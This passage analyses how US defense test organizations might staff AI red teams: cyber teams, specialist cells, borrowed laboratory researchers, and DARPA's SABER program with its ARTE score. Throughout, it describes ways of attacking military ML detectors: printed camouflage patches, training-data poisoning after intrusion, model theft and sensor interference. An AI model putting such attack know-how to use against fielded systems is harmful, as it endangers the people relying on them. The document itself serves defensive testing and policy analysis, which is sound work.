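A penetration tester usually needs to break into a server only once to show that it is vulnerable. Attacks on a detector can be less consistent. The same painted panel may hide a truck on one pass and fail on the next, so the useful result is a success rate. Cinà and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of test inputs on which an attack causes a wrong answer while keeping the change to the input within a set limit. The rate depends heavily on that limit, so it means little unless the report also states the limit.

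Suppose the drone makes 30 passes over a painted truck and the detector finds it every time. If the panel's true success rate is p and the passes are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰,

which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. At 95% confidence, the panel could still work on up to about 10% of passes. An enemy with 40 painted trucks might get nearly four of them past the detector. To bring the limit down to 1%, the testers would need 299 passes without a single success.

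The passes are seldom independent. If the testers fly ten passes on each of three days, and the result depends almost entirely on the day's light, they have closer to three trials than 30, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. More flights on the same three days would hardly lower it.

The limit also applies only to the panel they tried. Suppose their panel works on 2% of passes, while an expert could design one that works on 60%. The weaker panel has about a 55% chance of failing on all 30 passes (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), and the expert's would succeed on about 18 of them. More passes with the weaker panel would give a more precise estimate of its own success rate, but not of the expert panel's. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists the belief that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as one that researchers rely on but never check.

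Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting the best one for each picture. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, their average success rate is 40%. But if they fool it on different pictures, an attacker who can choose which attack to use on each picture succeeds on 80. This method suits an enemy who can edit each image and test it first on a copy of the model. An enemy who paints a truck must use one pattern for the whole mission, so testers should then count the best single pattern.

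These calculations don't require a machine learning specialist. Military testers also calculate how often missiles hit, and a cyber red team could borrow a statistician. Choosing an attack strong enough to make the rate worth measuring is harder, so the statistics mostly add to the earlier argument about expertise.

### Enough practice to stay current

Red teams that attack models also have to keep up with a field that changes quickly. The National Academies committee expected attacks on AI to evolve as fast as network attacks did in the early 2000s. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), recommended that the Air Force track people with AI testing skills throughout their careers, find out how many it has, and move more of them into test organizations. The recommendations cover AI testers in general, but a red team would clearly lose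 expertise if the service moved one of its members to unrelated work after two years.

Members of a specialist cell would also get more practice. If the Department of Defense tests 12 models a year and divides the work evenly among six cyber red teams, each team tests two. A single cell would test all 12 and see the same mistakes recur in different programs. DOT&E's cyber assessment program has rarely covered AI, so few red teams probably get regular practice testing it there. However, there may also be too little of this work to keep a full-time cell busy.

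The committee expected defenses and policies to become more settled after the rapid change, as they did in network security. If that happens, attacks on models will become easier to teach, and the case for a separate career will weaken.

### Whether cybersecurity is the wrong home

Some people object to treating AI flaws as cybersecurity problems. Security teams usually record a flaw in a particular version of a product, with steps that reproduce it and a fix. A finding such as "this panel hides a truck on 40% of overhead passes in dry weather" doesn't fit that format well, because it holds only under certain conditions and may have no fix. A drone's detector that misses trucks in snow fits even worse, because no attacker is involved. A security team could reasonably decline that report, although the flaw matters just as much to the people relying on the drone.

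Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee have argued for a disclosure process designed for flaws in machine learning, instead of the one used for software vulnerabilities. Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed a center that would pass reports about AI flaws to everyone affected, along with disclosure programs modeled on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. These proposals concern commercial AI and don't mean that an army needs a separate attack team. Although they are meant to move beyond cybersecurity, they also borrow a good deal from it, including bug bounties.

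The National Academies take a middle position. They think the same basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as to aircraft and cyber systems, but list major differences, such as the central role of data and the lack of a clear line between developmental and operational tests. Some of these differences have since narrowed, because the newest cyber testing manual also describes testing as a cycle.

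Advocates of retraining, such as Sinha and colleagues, reply that adversaries ignore the boundary. An enemy might steal aerial photographs from a labeling contractor, train a substitute detector on them, and use it to design a panel. If the cyber team records the stolen photographs as a minor leak, and the cell separately records a panel that works only when its designer has such photographs, nobody may notice that the two findings add up to a serious attack. This is a strong argument against separate plans and databases, but a weaker one against separate specialties, because specialists can share a plan and report their findings together.

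### What officials have proposed

The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) says the Department of the Air Force "must establish dedicated independent AI red teams". It compares them with cyber red teams and with "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in training. The AI red teams would answer to a senior official in charge of AI testing. They would be independent but not cut off from the rest of the test organization.

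In its formal recommendation, which is softer, the committee asks the department to establish "an activity" focused on red-teaming AI systems, test against the threats that the activity uncovers, and coordinate investments to address them. The department could satisfy that wording with an existing office. The committee also wanted the red teams to presume attack at every stage, including cyberattacks and poisoning, so its dedicated teams would need intrusion skills or help from people who have them.

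The committee drew on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded in 2021 that AI would need "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation. In passages the committee quotes, the commission called for continuous testing over a system's life and for guidance on datasets for robustness testing and red-teaming. The commission does not say in those passages who should carry out the attacks.

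In October 2023, Alexander, DOT&E's chief learning and AI officer, listed "defining cyber-T&E and new requirements for AI red teams" among the office's research priorities in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The item groups AI red teams with cyber testing, and it could mean either new units or new duties for existing ones. The department's December 2024 testing manual did not settle the question.

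The committee reported in 2023 that the AI assurance division of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office offered red team assessments to other organizations, and that the office had a red-teaming handbook. DARPA has since started its SABER program. These efforts indicate official interest in specialized attackers, but they don't show that a cell separate from the cyber red teams finds more flaws than a retrained cyber red team would.

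### The access an enemy would have to win

A cell can also exaggerate the danger. Its members typically start with the model file on their own computer, while an enemy would have to steal the file, capture a drone or attack without either. The National Academies judged that the most likely attacks on AI come through ordinary cyber access, and that familiar threats such as software flaws and insiders often outweigh the new ones.

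Suppose a cell with the model file can design a panel that hides a truck on 80% of passes, but an enemy has only a 10% chance of obtaining the file. If the enemy can't design the panel without the file, its chance of hiding the truck on a given pass is 8% (0.1 × 0.8). A cell that reports only the 80% therefore makes the threat look ten times as large as it is, while a cyber team's 10% leaves out what the enemy could do with the file. The owner needs both numbers because closing the route to the file and hardening the detector are different repairs with different costs.

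Supporters of specialist cells can answer that an enemy doesn't always need the model file. An attack built on a similar model may also work against the drone's detector, and changing the scene, for example with camouflage, requires no intrusion. The objection is therefore much weaker for camouflage than for poisoned training data.

They can also defend the assumption of access as a deliberate choice. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries, since a defense that depends on keeping these details secret may fail once they leak. US cyber testing does something similar in its cooperative phase. Assuming access is reasonable as long as the report states what the cell assumed and nobody presents the worst case as a forecast.

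The committee proposed research on two kinds of attack, which differ in how much a cell could do by itself. In the first, the enemy never breaks into a network but uses camouflage, concealment and denial to influence the model's training or evade the finished model. A cell with access to a test range could imitate much of this alone. In the second, the enemy tries to break in and then attacks the model in various ways. A cell without intrusion skills would need the cyber red teams for this, and they are already short of people. If it had to wait months for them, it would be tempted to skip the break-in and assume that the enemy already had the model file.

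## The case for borrowing laboratory researchers

A test organization has to pay a specialist cell all year, although it may need to test a difficult model only a few times. It could instead borrow a scientist from a university, a national laboratory or a government-sponsored research center for the weeks when it needs one.

Few people invent attacks on models. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 studies that broke image defenses, the 2023 study of poisoned web datasets and the 2025 paper on how hard it still is to judge robustness. A researcher of that standing is unlikely to take a permanent job testing drones but might agree to do it for a month. They would also bring recent methods, because people who publish attacks have to follow the field. The 2018 study defeated defenses the year a leading conference accepted them, so a training course written a year earlier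 would not have covered them.

Newer methods may matter less than this suggests, since the 2020 study broke thirteen defenses with existing techniques. A visitor may contribute mainly by knowing which attack to adapt, and that judgment goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of new methods.

Hiring is also difficult. DOT&E wrote in its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) that it could not realistically keep enlarging the test workforce to match its needs, and that it competes with companies like Google and Amazon for people with software skills. Laboratories recruit from the same market, but a loan lets several programs share one researcher with scarce skills.

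How much borrowing saves depends on how much work there is. If 12 models a year each need four weeks of a specialist's time, the total is 48 weeks. A permanent cell of five people who each work 46 weeks a year supplies 230 weeks. If a borrowed researcher costs twice as much per week as a permanent employee, 48 borrowed weeks cost the same as 96 weeks of permanent staff time, less than half the cost of the cell. Borrowing stays cheaper than the cell until demand passes 115 weeks a year, or about 29 models. One permanent expert could cover 46 of the 48 weeks for even less money. However, few people know painted patterns, poisoning and model theft equally well, and a borrower can pick a different specialist for each job.

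### How the Pentagon borrows experts

DOT&E already does this for network attacks. Its Cyber Assessment Program has an Advanced Cyber Operations team drawn from certified red teams, national laboratories, research centers, universities and industry. Team members assess new technologies, reinforce the regular red teams and help them imitate more capable enemies. In fiscal year 2023 they supported cyber tests of the F-35 fighter and assessments of aircraft transponders, and helped prepare for assessments of AI. DOT&E expected demand for them to keep growing. It described them as "master-level cyber operators", so the team is evidence that lending works for networks, but weaker evidence that it can supply people who know how to fool a detector.

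In the same year, the program stepped up its work on AI test methods with the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, research centers, national laboratories, academia and the cyber red teams. It ran the first of a series of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, on a technology the AI office had recommended. It also worked with a military test range to set up a lasting environment for AI assessments, and developed new attacks on AI. The AI office was to supply models still under development so red teams could practice attacking them. Outside experts were therefore doing this work for the cyber teams and also helping to prepare them for it.

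DOT&E's later tables of the program's activities list few AI assessments. The fiscal year 2023 table had no separate entry for AI, the 2024 table counted two AI and machine learning assessments among 78 events, and the 2025 table counted one among 72. It is unclear from these counts whether visiting researchers took part or what the assessments found. A budget description on HigherGov, a site that collects government contracting data, includes developing a counter-AI capability among planned improvements to the red teams. In its newest annual report, DOT&E still called for both advanced training of government staff and partnerships with academia, national laboratories and industry.

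Some collaborations produce methods rather than tests. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) was a collaboration between researchers from Purdue and Virginia Tech and DOT&E's Kristen Alexander. Laboratories can also supply people who work on the software around a model. A red-teaming project at Idaho National Laboratory dealt with vulnerabilities in widely used machine learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, that could let an attacker into many different systems.

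### Sandia's procedure

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, an article sponsored by the Department of Defense, six researchers at Sandia National Laboratories describe how to attack and evaluate a system with a learned component. They follow the eight steps of a typical red team engagement: agree on the goal and scope, staff the team, gather information, scan the system, look for vulnerabilities, exploit them, analyze the impact and write the report. The team must include experts in machine learning and in attacks on it. The researchers assume a conventional cyber assessment will take place alongside the engagement.

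One of the assessment's three parts covers cyber weaknesses around the model. On the drone, the team would look for ways to swap the saved model file, change the alert threshold or overwrite stored photographs.

Another kind of test looks for performance gaps that arise without an attacker. The team compares the training photographs with pictures from the places where the drone will fly, reviews the code and, if it can, retrains the model independently. It also checks performance on important subgroups. A detector that finds 90% of all trucks but only 50% of snow-covered ones would fail this test, even if no enemy could get near it.

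The remaining part covers weaknesses to adversarial attacks, including evasion, poisoning and theft of the model or its training data. The team's specialist in adversarial machine learning coordinates the attacks, with advice from people who know the mission. They prioritize attacks that are possible under the agreed threat model.

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023), a set of slides by the article's lead author, distinguishes assessment from ordinary testing. A test compares a system with its requirements, while an assessment looks for vulnerabilities even in a system that meets them. Before the attacks begin, the people responsible for the system rate the consequences that worry them most. Afterwards, the team matches each flaw to those ratings. If a commander cares far more about missile launchers than supply trucks, a panel that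 hides only supply trucks ranks lower, however clever the attack is.

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* also rates how much each part of the assessment depends on various kinds of access. "Critical" means the team cannot do that part satisfactorily without the access, and "high" means it can find another way, usually at extra cost. "Medium" access is useful, and "low" is optional. The table gives some of the ratings.

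| Item | Cyber weaknesses | Performance gaps | Adversarial weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Source code for the model | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Model as deployed | Critical | High | High |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |

The "low" rating in the last row is questionable. If "operational environment" includes weather and altitude as well as computers, the rating is wrong for an attack with a painted truck, which may work in the laboratory and fail from 500 meters.

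Sandia's researchers call their procedure a starting point and do not report applying it to any system. The procedure is a sensible plan for a visiting team, but it provides no evidence that such a team finds flaws that others would miss.

### Full access and clean pictures

In published attacks, the attacker often has the model file and clean digital images. The National Academies expect the Air Force to rely on cyber defenses that keep enemies from getting the data or querying the model. A borrowed researcher who starts with full access could therefore work for the entire loan period on an attack that an enemy could not attempt.

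Full access to the model makes good use of a researcher's short visit, because a researcher who has to find the model first may run out of time before attacking it. They can start with the model file, then repeat the attack with only what the enemy is likely to have. Suppose a panel designed with a drone's own model hides a truck from the drone on 80 of 100 passes, while one designed with a substitute model hides it on 30. The owner then knows that stealing the file would let the enemy hide the truck on 50 more passes in every 100, and can decide how much to spend on protecting the file.

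Clean pictures are harder to get. A borrowed researcher may design a pattern in two weeks and then have to wait for paint, an aircraft and suitable weather. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the Pentagon's testers lack suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI. A loan supplies only the expertise, so the borrower has to book the range before the researcher arrives, or have its own staff fly the trials and send back the results.

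### Clearances

The need for a security clearance excludes many academics, and even people with a clearance may not see enough intelligence about advanced enemies to imitate them fully. DOT&E reported that its own assessment teams are limited in this way because the intelligence is so highly classified.

National laboratories are the easiest places to borrow researchers from, since many of their staff already hold clearances. But the inventor of the most relevant attack may work at a university. In that case, a test organization can have the academic develop the attack on a public detector with public aerial photographs, then have a cleared tester apply it to the drone's detector.

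An academic can develop an attack on a substitute detector and have a tester run it on the real one. This works best when the two detectors are similar and the tester can adapt the attack. If the attack fails on the real detector, the academic may not be allowed to see why. By Sandia's ratings, a researcher without the training data or the trained model cannot do a satisfactory adversarial assessment. Dividing the job can therefore give the department access to a new method, but a failed attack is little evidence that the detector is secure.

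### New attacks and repeatable tests

Universities reward researchers for publishing something new, while a program manager needs to know whether version 7 of a detector is easier to fool than version 6. A visiting researcher might skip an old attack that works and try a new one that would make a better paper. They might also leave behind code that only they can run. This worry comes from how academic careers work, not from a record of failed loans of researchers to the military, but it is reasonable.

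Sandia's procedure addresses part of this problem by requiring a report detailed enough for others to reproduce the attack. The team must also record what it could not assess and the risk that this leaves. A borrower can write both requirements into the agreement and ask the visitor to try the standard attacks before inventing new ones. It could also let the visitor publish the general method later, without the details of the drone, because good researchers would otherwise have less reason to come.

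### Lenders with a stake in the result

A laboratory that helped build a detector should not judge whether that detector is safe. Its staff may miss the same flaws as the developers, and the laboratory could lose its next contract if it reports a bad result. Spring and Bawa likewise count only third-party evaluations as AI red-teaming.

The developers still know things the attackers need. Smith's suggested team includes the system's machine learning developer, but also an "independent" machine learning expert and an "independent" expert in attacks. The developer can explain, for example, why the software discards blurred frames, and someone else can decide how to exploit that behavior.

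Conflicts of interest are not always obvious. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the Department of Energy, and Honeywell also sells aerospace equipment. If the drone contained Honeywell parts, the test organization would have to ask whether Sandia's researchers were free to criticize them. The same question arises with members of the Advanced Cyber Operations team who come from industry. The test organization can usually go to another laboratory, but the shortage of experts that makes borrowing attractive also makes it harder to find a laboratory with no connection to the system, particularly if a few laboratories advise most programs.

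### What remains when the visitor leaves

A researcher who returns to the university takes their knowledge with them, though permanent staff leave too. DOT&E wrote in its report on fiscal year 2023 that the cyber red teams had lost many of their experienced operators over several years and would need many more years to replace them. But a resident expert who stays for three years can train colleagues, while a visitor may spend the whole month on the test.

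The remedy is to turn the visiting researchers' work into tools and written procedures. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Acquisition Innovation Research Center, 2023) covers the base year of a university-led project on testing AI and other systems that keep changing. The center (2025) reported that by the next phase the team had worked with industry and government to build an "AI/ML Test Hub" for quick and consistent assessments, and was still developing tools and training material. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity, listed an appendix on AI-enabled systems, due that August, as part of the guidance for developmental cyber testing.

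Attack tools can fail without anyone noticing. In one case, two software libraries' versions of the same attack gave very different results. So a departing researcher should leave behind a practice detector with a known weakness. If the researcher's panel hides a truck from this detector in 85 of 100 test pictures, a tester who later gets only 20 knows the setup is wrong and can fix it before trusting a test in which a real drone seems to resist the attack. Even a working tool doesn't give testers the skill to change the attack when the developers add a new defense.

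### Which jobs to lend out

Designing a new attack is a good reason to borrow a researcher because it takes rare skill for a limited time. Reviewing a negative result is an even better reason. If the resident team cannot fool a detector, an outside expert can study the team's code and records for a few days and judge whether a flaw in the attack was the cause. The team can send those records to a cleared laboratory, so the expert doesn't have to come to the range.

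Borrowing is poorly suited to routine retesting. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organization tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. This work continues for as long as the drone is in service. If developers update each of the 12 models every month and each update needs a week of testing, yearly testing would rise from 48 weeks to 192. At double the weekly rate, borrowing would cost as much as 384 weeks of permanent staff time, compared with 230 for the cell.

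The resident team can run the saved attacks after each update and call the researcher back when the results change sharply. If the old panel hid trucks on 80% of passes before an update but only 5% after it, it would be worth having the researcher spend a week designing a new panel to find out whether the detector is really more robust.

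## The case for one mixed team, and DARPA's SABER program

Supporters of a mixed team think no single specialty can carry out a whole attack on a fielded system. For example, an intruder working alone might copy a drone's model file but leave behind the code that prepares images for the model, which a machine learning specialist also needs. If they had planned the attack together, the specialist could have asked for both files while the intruder still had access. Separate units could also agree on a list of files, but only if each knows what the other will need.

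*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends "multifunctional" teams that examine both the model itself and the whole system, which they follow through seven stages from the first idea to retirement. Findings at each level should guide the work at the other. For example, if the detector misses trucks in blurred pictures, the team should look for what could blur the drone's video. If the drone is about to move to a snowy region, the team should change how it tests the model.

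The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments, and it is mainly about generative AI. Its ideal team includes policy experts, ethicists and people who know the setting where the system will be used. A program office could follow this advice and still have nobody on the team who can break into a network. The paper also acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI systems, and that its proposals would be hard to coordinate.

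The fullest trial of a mixed team for military systems is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a two-year program at DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research.

### What DARPA thinks is missing

In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), program manager Nathaniel Bastian said that no well-developed capability exists for testing fielded military AI against these attacks under realistic conditions. In his slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), he made the stronger claim that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist". He listed the gaps as tools, tactics, a test ground where teams can combine physical and digital attacks, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

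The milder claim is easier to defend because the department had already run a few assessments of AI. DARPA also had a new program, SABER, to justify. But a few assessments don't amount to much of a capability, and the lack of certification is a real obstacle for any new unit, since cyber red teams already have a certification process.

Bastian modeled the missing process on the six phases of cybersecurity testing. The department has since replaced those phases with a repeating cycle, so anyone who adopts SABER's methods will have to fit them into that cycle instead.

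### Four kinds of method

DARPA wants its red team to combine physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare methods. Electronic warfare means using radio, light or other emissions to control the electromagnetic environment or disrupt sensors.

The program's formal call for bids, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives an example of most of these. A physical specialist might develop a glare-resistant printing material that reproduces a pattern's colors accurately. A cyber specialist might break into the store of retraining data and poison the data so that a vehicle drives badly in one kind of terrain but still performs well on the test range. An electronic warfare specialist might disturb several sensors subtly enough to mislead the model without blinding it. Adversarial AI supplies the calculations behind these attacks,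 such as which pattern to print or which pictures to alter.

DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain". Against the reconnaissance drone, an intruder could steal the detector's parameters, a machine learning specialist could use them to design a pattern, and a materials specialist could print it. If the drone also had a thermal camera, an electronic warfare operator could interfere with the camera while the truck was in view.

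Bastian claimed that no earlier work had combined all four methods for this purpose. Outsiders can't check that claim against classified work, but it is consistent with the published research.

### Who does what

DARPA hires several research firms to build attacks and another to combine them into a single toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit against real systems. DARPA planned to draw this team from national laboratories, university-affiliated and government-sponsored research centers, and government experts. Bastian's slides also show military operators in the red team. Research groups already working for DARPA or the government supply the vehicles and drones.

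The firms supply their tools, attend the exercises and help the government team, which leads the development of tactics. SABER therefore also relies on borrowed laboratory staff, but they work beside people from other fields for two years instead of being lent out for one test.

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether a team with only offensive cyber skills could compete, or whether it also needed experts in other kinds of attack, such as attacks using physical objects. DARPA answered that a cyber-only team "would definitely be competitive", because DARPA itself would combine the winning bidders into one red team. It gave no extra credit to bidders who offered every skill.

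This is probably the clearest official statement that people who break into networks belong in an AI red team, though it doesn't mean that they could be the whole team. A cyber bidder had to explain how its intrusion would change what the AI did, and DARPA wanted bidders to have experience attacking AI with limited access. Even the intrusion specialists would therefore need to know enough about models to choose a useful target.

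### Earning access, and using it on the AI

The red team starts without credentials, backdoors or model parameters. To alter the training data, it has to find a way into the data store. DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee that the system's owners would train on the altered data. These conditions are much closer to an enemy's than those of a laboratory experiment in which the researcher poisons the data and then trains the model.

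The rule has some exceptions. DARPA told bidders that it would give the red team general information about each system and would experiment with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" apparently means even less access than black-box. Comparing these conditions could produce one of the program's most useful results, because system owners would learn how much protecting the model file helps.

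In SABER, a cyberattack counts only if it affects the AI. The red team may use one to steal the AI's parameters for a later attack, or to change the parameters or sensor data so that a vehicle steers the wrong way. It isn't allowed to take over the steering directly. DARPA also told a bidder that it wasn't interested in cyberattacks on the command-and-control nodes of the system's owners.

The rule keeps SABER from becoming an ordinary penetration test, but it also makes the red team less like a real enemy, who would be willing to take over the steering. On the reconnaissance drone, raising the alert threshold in a settings file might break the rule, because the threshold acts on the detector's output and the detector itself would work normally. SABER can show how badly an enemy could disrupt the AI, but not whether an enemy would attack the AI when an easier target was available.

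### What the score rewards

DARPA scores the red team with a formula called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1/(aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a drone normally completes 18 of 20 missions but only 9 under attack, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and set the importance of each term. The score rises as the attack becomes more damaging, faster or cheaper.

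The table compares some invented attacks under two sets of weights.

| Attack | P | T | C | Score with a = 0.6, b = c = 0.2 | Score with a = 0.8, b = c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.22 |
| Intrusion that alters the model's parameters | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.17 | 3.03 |
| Patch designed with stolen parameters | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.33 | 2.94 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

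For the printed patch, the first set of weights gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40, and 1/0.40 = 2.50. The patch ranks above the intrusion under these weights and below it under the others. If time and cost always share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when a passes two thirds. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the people who design and print patterns look more effective than the people who break into networks.

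DARPA gave no values for the weights in its call for bids, and said they might change between the two exercises because the systems have different uses. This is reasonable, since a commander who needs to stop a vehicle within the hour cares more about time than one planning a campaign. DARPA also designed the formula to show a range of workable attacks and the trade-offs between them, rather than a single winner. But a reader who sees only that one method scored 3.0 and another 2.4 can't tell which profession a red team should hire from.

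The patch designed with stolen parameters uses more of the team's skills, but it does not rank first under either set of weights because the team has to spend time and money on two jobs. It could rank first with other numbers. A mixed team may benefit even when it uses only one kind of attack, because it can choose the best of several.

With a = 0.4 and b = c = 0.3, a team that does nothing would score 2.5, while the intrusion would score only 1.69 despite destroying four fifths of the system's performance. Any report of ARTE should therefore give P as well.

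DARPA wants the score to rise by 10% over the baseline after three months of each exercise, 20% after six and 40% after nine. Part of such a gain could be luck. Suppose the drone completes 9 of 20 missions against the patch in the table, then 7 of 20 in the next experiment. P falls to 0.39 and the score rises from 2.5 to 3.0, a gain of 20%. But if the drone's true chance of success under attack is 45%, the number of missions it completes out of 20 has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the same attack could easily produce both results.

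The score can also reach its target even if the attack does no more damage. Under the first set of weights, the intrusion's score would rise 40% if the team reduced T from 0.9 to 0.55 and C from 0.8 to 0.49. A test organization would welcome a faster and cheaper attack, but the drone would be no easier to defeat.

### Schedule, contracts and results

DARPA planned four months of preparation, two exercises of nine months each, and two months to finish the toolkit and documents. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives to a destination. In the second, the team tries to make drones with rotors fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each. The first experiment uses only existing tools and sets the baseline.

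The program started later than planned. Military Aerospace's *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025) reported that DARPA moved the proposal deadline from May 6 to June 3, 2025. DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November, but the first known contracts began on February 1, 2026.

Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075, runs until January 31, 2028, and attracted 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). An official notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3,888,370 award to a BAE Systems company, also dated February 1. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE is to develop techniques of all four kinds and that more awards might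 follow.

In May, Kitware (2026), a research software company, announced a two-year SABER contract worth $4 million. Kitware leads the development of physical attacks and works with Scientific Systems Company, which has experience with autonomous systems. The firm integrating the toolkit isn't named in the public announcements, and there may be other contractors.

If DARPA counts its 24 months from February 2026, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second from March to November 2027. On that schedule, the baseline experiment and the first experiment with new tools should have taken place by the end of August 2026. Neither DARPA nor these contractors appear to have published any results by early October. The lack of published results is weak evidence about how the work is going, because much of the program is classified and DARPA must approve anything its contractors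 publish.

### The comparison SABER leaves out

Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new methods and tools can assess military AI better than a team without them. To test this, the government team first uses existing methods in a baseline experiment. But that team is already mixed, so a 40% gain would show that the tools helped, not that a mixed team does better than a cyber red team or a specialist cell.

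Practice could also explain some of the gain. By the ninth month, the red team will have attacked the same type of vehicle several times and will know how it behaves. DARPA intends to repeat the exercise on a drone, which will show whether the tools work on a different machine. The repeat won't separate the tools' effect from that of practice, because the team will again improve over nine months.

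DARPA could test whether a mixed team works better by giving a cyber team, a group of machine learning researchers and a mixed team the same vehicle, starting access and number of weeks. This would be expensive, and the teams would differ in talent as well as specialty. A cheaper method would be to record which specialists each successful attack in SABER needed, and at which step. If nearly all the damaging attacks needed both a cyber specialist and a machine learning specialist, the case for a mixed team would be much stronger. If most needed only one or the other, separate teams would do nearly as well.

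### What a mixed team costs

The three known contracts total about $12.6 million, not counting the cost of the government team, the vehicles and the test ranges. Even so, that is a lot of money for eight one-week experiments.

Much of the money pays for tools that later teams could reuse. The contracts would come to about $210,000 per test if teams used the toolkit in 60 tests, or $2.1 million per test if they used it in only six. According to the BAE notice, there is little or no past data for estimating how much work the project needs. Officials wrote this to justify reimbursing costs instead of fixing a price, so it may be partly a formality, but it suggests that nobody yet has a reliable budget for such a team.

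A permanent mixed team would also have people with nothing to do in some tests. If it had two specialists in each of the four methods, a test of painted trucks might occupy only four of the eight. A small core could plan every attack and call in the others when needed, but an intruder called in halfway through a test would have missed the discussion of which files to steal. Early planning of this kind is one of the main reasons to have a mixed team.

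### Getting the specialists to work together

The ground vehicle probably has optical and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. DARPA expects the red team to consider effects on several sensors. A pattern that fools the camera may have no effect on the vehicle if the lidar still detects a clear road. The person who places the pattern and the person who interferes with the lidar therefore have to agree on where and when the vehicle will pass, and on what each sensor should report. If they worked in separate units, the camera could easily report an obstacle that the lidar doesn't, and the vehicle's software might resolve the conflict correctly.

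SABER gives much of this coordination to the integrating firm. Its software must produce attacks that lose little strength when the team prints or transmits them, and must improve an attack as the team learns more about the system. DARPA requires the other firms and the government team to give this firm everything they create. The contractors include commercial rivals, who would otherwise have good reason to keep their best methods to themselves.

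Secrecy makes coordination harder. Everyone in the exercises needs at least a SECRET clearance, and researchers without one can work only on the unclassified parts. Techniques classified above SECRET are outside the program. Experts in cyber or electronic warfare may therefore be unable to use some of their strongest methods, and the red team may look weaker than a capable enemy. A permanent team could work at a higher level of classification, but it would have even fewer machine learning researchers to choose from.

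### Whether the team outlasts the program

DARPA wants SABER to produce tools and lessons that others can use. An early notice reprinted by SAM Daily (2025) described a toolkit that would also equip future AI red teams in the Defense Department and the wider US government. The government team is to write up its tactics and lessons during the exercises.

DARPA named DOT&E, US Cyber Command and the Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which provides simulated threats for tests, as intended partners for the handover. SIGNAL Media also lists the National Security Agency among the organizations working with the program. These partners could receive the toolkit without keeping the team. Lockheed Martin's contract ends in January 2028, and its staff will presumably move to other work unless somebody pays them to stay. DARPA has not publicly named an organization that will employ the specialists,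 certify them or give them a permanent place to practice.

If the partners keep only the toolkit, their existing staff will have to run it. In his slides, Bastian hopes eventually to have an AI agent that takes information about a system and recommends which attacks to try. A cyber red team with such an agent might not need a machine learning specialist for routine tests, but somebody would still have to check the attacks that failed.

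The toolkit may arrive late even if it works. DARPA aimed the program at systems that armed forces could deploy within one to three years, and by January 2028 nearly three years will have passed since the call for bids. One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, another DARPA program, and DARPA neither confirmed nor denied it. In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, testers described RACER's vehicles as ready to deploy on many kinds of mission, including carrying food and ammunition. The toolkit also leaves out generative AI. If armed forces start to use generative AI in vehicles and drones, the next red team will need new attacks and perhaps a different mix of people.

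## Whether defeating a fielded model takes machine learning skill

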